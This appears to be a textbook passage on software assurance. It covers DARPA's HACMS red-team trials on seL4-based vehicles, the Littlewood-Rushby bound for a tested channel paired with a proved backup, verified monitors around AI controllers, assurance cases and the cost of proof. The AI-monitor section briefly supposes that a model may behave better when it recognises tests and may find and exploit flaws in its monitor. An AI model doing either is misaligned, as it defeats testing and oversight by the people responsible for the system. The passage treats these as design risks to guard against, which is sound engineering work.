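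None of these steps can find every forgotten requirement. This is a serious limit, because Moy and Ledinot report that errors found in software already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

### The HACMS helicopter

The American defence research agency DARPA combined proof and red-teaming in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how a professional red team began by attacking unmodified vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

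The red team took over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. The helicopter took less than an hour to compromise, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. Researchers and Boeing engineers then rebuilt the software in stages, and the red team attacked again after each one:

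| Target | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified vehicles | Six weeks, the documents and the source code | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | The same, but only attacks by radio | No break-in |
| Quadcopter and helicopter with isolated camera software | Also full control of the camera software | The attackers could wreck the camera software but not reach anything else |
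| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Some subsystems compromised, but the helicopter kept flying safely |

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a helicopter with one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for the camera and for communication with the ground. The engineers put seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, on the mission computer and divided its software into compartments. The camera software ran on ordinary Linux in one compartment, and the engineers expected it to have security flaws. But seL4 comes with a proof that a program in one compartment can't change anything in another except through permitted channels, so the engineers didn't have to prove anything about Linux.

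They were confident enough to run the final attack with a safety pilot on board, though DARPA's *HACMS* reports two test pilots.

Much of the software had weaker guarantees than seL4. The researchers wrote many of the new components in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program does the right thing. The helicopter's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, and no proof covered the security of the whole vehicle.

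The guarantee also did not cover some attacks. Anyone can jam a radio link, so the researchers proved only that the quadcopter would act on valid commands that reached it. An attacker who stole an operator's identity could order a crash, because a military aircraft has to obey its legitimate users.

The red team's failure is good evidence, because the same kind of search had quickly found flaws in the original vehicles. Suppose the rebuilt software had a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the red team had a 90% chance of finding it. The chance of a flaw would then fall to about 9%, by the formula for a search that finds nothing. DARPA (2025) reports that nobody has hacked the system since. But AI models now find flaws that experts missed for decades, so a clean result from 2017 is weaker evidence about today's attackers. The proof about seL4 doesn't lose value in this way, because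 a cleverer attacker still can't get out of the compartment if the proof's assumptions hold.

### A tested system with a proved backup

Suppose a nuclear reactor has two shutdown systems, called channels, and either can shut it down alone. If both run ordinary software, they will tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as programs did in the experiments with coding agents. So if each channel fails on one demand in 10,000, we can't multiply these figures to conclude that both fail on only one in 100 million.

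Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying probabilities is valid. The idea came from Britain's Sizewell B power station, which has a main shutdown system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one.

Let *a* be the probability that the complex, tested channel fails on a random demand. Let *b* be the probability that the simple, proved channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then:

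*Probability that both fail on a demand ≤ a × b*

A perfect simple channel never fails, so both channels can fail together only if the simple one is imperfect and the complex one fails. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The probability that the simple channel is imperfect can be multiplied by the known probability, *a*, that the complex channel will fail on the next demand. A design flaw in the simple channel is either there or not, whatever that demand is, so learning that it exists doesn't change *a*.

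If *a* is 10^-4 and *b* is 10^-3, the bound is 10^-7, or one joint failure in ten million demands. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30 million demands without a failure, compared with 30,000 to show that *a* is 10^-4.

The 10^-7 is an average over two possibilities. The simple channel has a 99.9% chance of being perfect, in which case the two channels will never fail together. If it has a flaw, a 0.1% chance, they may fail together on as many as one demand in 10,000. Every copy would have the same flaw, so 10,000 machines that each faced one demand a day could have about one joint failure a day among them.

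The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Each channel can make the system safe without the other.
- The tests used realistic demands, and the oracle detected every failure.
- "Perfect" means that the simple channel never fails dangerously in use. A valid proof from a wrong specification isn't enough.
- Nothing can make both channels fail together, such as a shared sensor or the same misunderstanding of what the reactor needs.

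Shared causes are the hardest to rule out. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for them, which makes the bound approximately C + *a* × *b*. They suggest 10^-5 as a cautious value for C, which brings the total to about 1.01 × 10^-5, roughly 100 times higher than *a* × *b* alone. Improving the proof of the simple channel would hardly lower the total, so the engineers should spend their time on the shared sensors and requirements.

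People also don't know the exact values of *a* and *b*. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later gave a rule for handling this, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *a* is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that *b* is below 10^-3, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 10^-7, leaving aside shared causes.

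The weakest part of the calculation is the value of *b*. A value of 10^-3 means that if engineers built and proved 1,000 such channels, about one would have a dangerous flaw, but nobody has a track record like that to consult. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible for very simple channels, but acknowledge that there is no experience in assessing them. The channel also includes any unverified code around the proved part, which is where researchers found most of the bugs in earlier verified systems.

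### An AI controller with a verified monitor

When an AI is too complicated to prove safe, engineers can let it control the machine and add a monitor, a small verified program that checks whether the machine is about to break a safety rule. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback.

In the delivery cart from the last section, the AI would choose the route and speed. The monitor would compare the distance to the nearest object with the cart's stopping distance, and the fallback would be to brake. The proof has to cover the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not the AI, so the company can update the AI without redoing the proof.

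If the AI does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the monitor is imperfect with probability 10^-3, the combined rate is at most 10^-7 per hour, plus the rate of failures from shared causes, as with the reactor. If the monitor gets its distances from the AI's own vision system, it will miss every object that the AI misses, so the cart needs a separate sensor for the monitor.

Testing may also underestimate the AI's failure rate, because a model that recognises tests can behave better in them than in use. A cautious engineer can set *a* to 1, assuming that the AI always tries to break the rule. The bound is then *b*, so there is still a 99.9% chance that the monitor will stop the AI every time. But if the monitor has a flaw, a capable AI may find it and exploit it repeatedly.

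HACMS tested something close to this worst case by giving the red team full control of the camera software. The vehicles also had a monitor of this kind, a verified "geofence" that overrode any other software commanding them to leave a permitted area. More recently, Collins Aerospace (2025) used an isolated compartment on seL4 to run software that coordinates several drones. The software needed no changes, and the drones completed a surveillance mission in simulation.

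Choosing the rule can be harder than verifying the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents on Airbus aircraft that show why.

In 1997, the pilots of an A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor designed to detect faulty data treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible. The aircraft was rolling faster than that, so the monitor correctly followed its rule and triggered a reset, which shut off the displays.

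In 2005, two engines of an A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of the fuel was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

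The multiplication doesn't reduce false alarms, because the monitor can cause one by itself, however reliable the AI is. An unnecessary stop delays a delivery cart by a few seconds, but on a motorway it could cause a crash, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The design works best when there is a fallback that is safe at any moment. For an AI agent that pays refunds, the monitor could hold any payment above a fixed limit until a person approves it. A chatbot can easily fall back on refusing to answer, but nobody can write a precise rule for when it should.

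### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe or secure enough. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In HACMS, for instance, one claim was that the aircraft carries out only unmodified commands from the ground station. That claim depends on two smaller ones, that the encryption is correct and that no command can reach the controls without passing through the decryption software. A tool called Resolute checked the second of these by tracing every route through the design, and updated the argument whenever the design changed.

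An assurance case for the delivery cart might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At full speed, the monitor brakes whenever its sensor reports an object within 17.5 metres | Machine-checked proof |
| The brakes slow the cart by at least 4 metres per second every second | Braking tests with worn tyres, heavy loads and wet roads |
| The sensor reports objects in time | Tests with many kinds of objects, in different weather and light |
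| The safety rule covers the collisions that matter | Red-teaming, and reports from carts in use |

Proof works best for requirements that people have stated precisely. Testing shows whether the model behind the proof fits the real world, and the proof lists its assumptions, so testers know what to measure. If they find that a cart brakes less well on ice than assumed, engineers can update the proof with the new figure and derive a longer safe distance.

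A red team looks for assumptions that nobody stated. One of its members might step in front of the cart and point out that the specification mentions only stationary objects. The engineers would then need a new rule for moving people, a new proof and new tests. In HACMS, too, one purpose of the attacks was to uncover assumptions the researchers had missed.

Counting each method's results only where they apply also prevents the common mistake of using more evidence about one part of a system to make up for missing evidence about another. If a specification omits a situation that never arose in a million miles of safe driving, those miles don't show that the car would handle it safely. Likewise, a longer proof doesn't show that an untested brake works.

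### Is proof worth the cost?

Fisher and colleagues, who helped run HACMS, wrote in 2017 that most software doesn't need to be verified. Proving seL4 correct took more than five times as much work as designing and writing it, not counting the work on tools. RockSalt, a program that confines untrusted code in a web browser, needed 10,000 lines of proof for about 100 lines of code. Verified programs also tended to be slower, because every optimisation needed its own proof. Code from the verified compiler CompCert ran about 12% slower than code from an ordinary compiler at a common setting.

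In some industries, proof was already cheaper than other ways of checking software. Aircraft makers can spend up to seven times as much on checking software as on the rest of its development, so replacing even some of the tests saves money. The savings also grow with repetition. Moy and Ledinot describe how engineers at Dassault, which makes business jets, spent about a month on each release checking by hand that abnormal inputs couldn't cause certain errors in the flight control software. Setting up an automated proof also took about a month, so it saved no time on the first release but about a month on each one after that.

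*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* puts the cost of building such systems on seL4 below that of traditional testing. The comparison comes from seL4's own developers and leaves out the years they had already spent on the kernel, but later users don't have to repeat that work.

AI has made proofs much less work to write, as the projects of 2026 show. People still have to decide what the program should do, read the specification and examine the trusted base, and repeat some of this whenever the requirements change. For a start-up that redesigns its app every week, these tasks may now take more effort than writing the proofs.

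Estimating the losses a proof would prevent can help a company decide whether to pay for one. Suppose a program has a 1% chance per year of a serious bug that a proof would prevent. If the bug would cost $10,000, the proof is worth about $100 a year, which would hardly pay for an hour of an expert's time. If the bug would cost $10 million, the proof is worth about $100,000 a year.

Some methods fall between testing and full proof, and take less work than full proof. Facebook's tool Infer automatically checks for a few common kinds of error, and in 2017 it took less than ten minutes to analyse a typical change to the company's phone apps. Proving that a program never crashes is another good option.

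The objection therefore still holds for much everyday software, where mistakes are visible and easy to fix and the requirements keep changing. It is much weaker for the components this software shares, such as operating-system kernels, compilers, and encryption and compression libraries. Thousands of programs can use the same proved component, so the cost of the proof per program is small.
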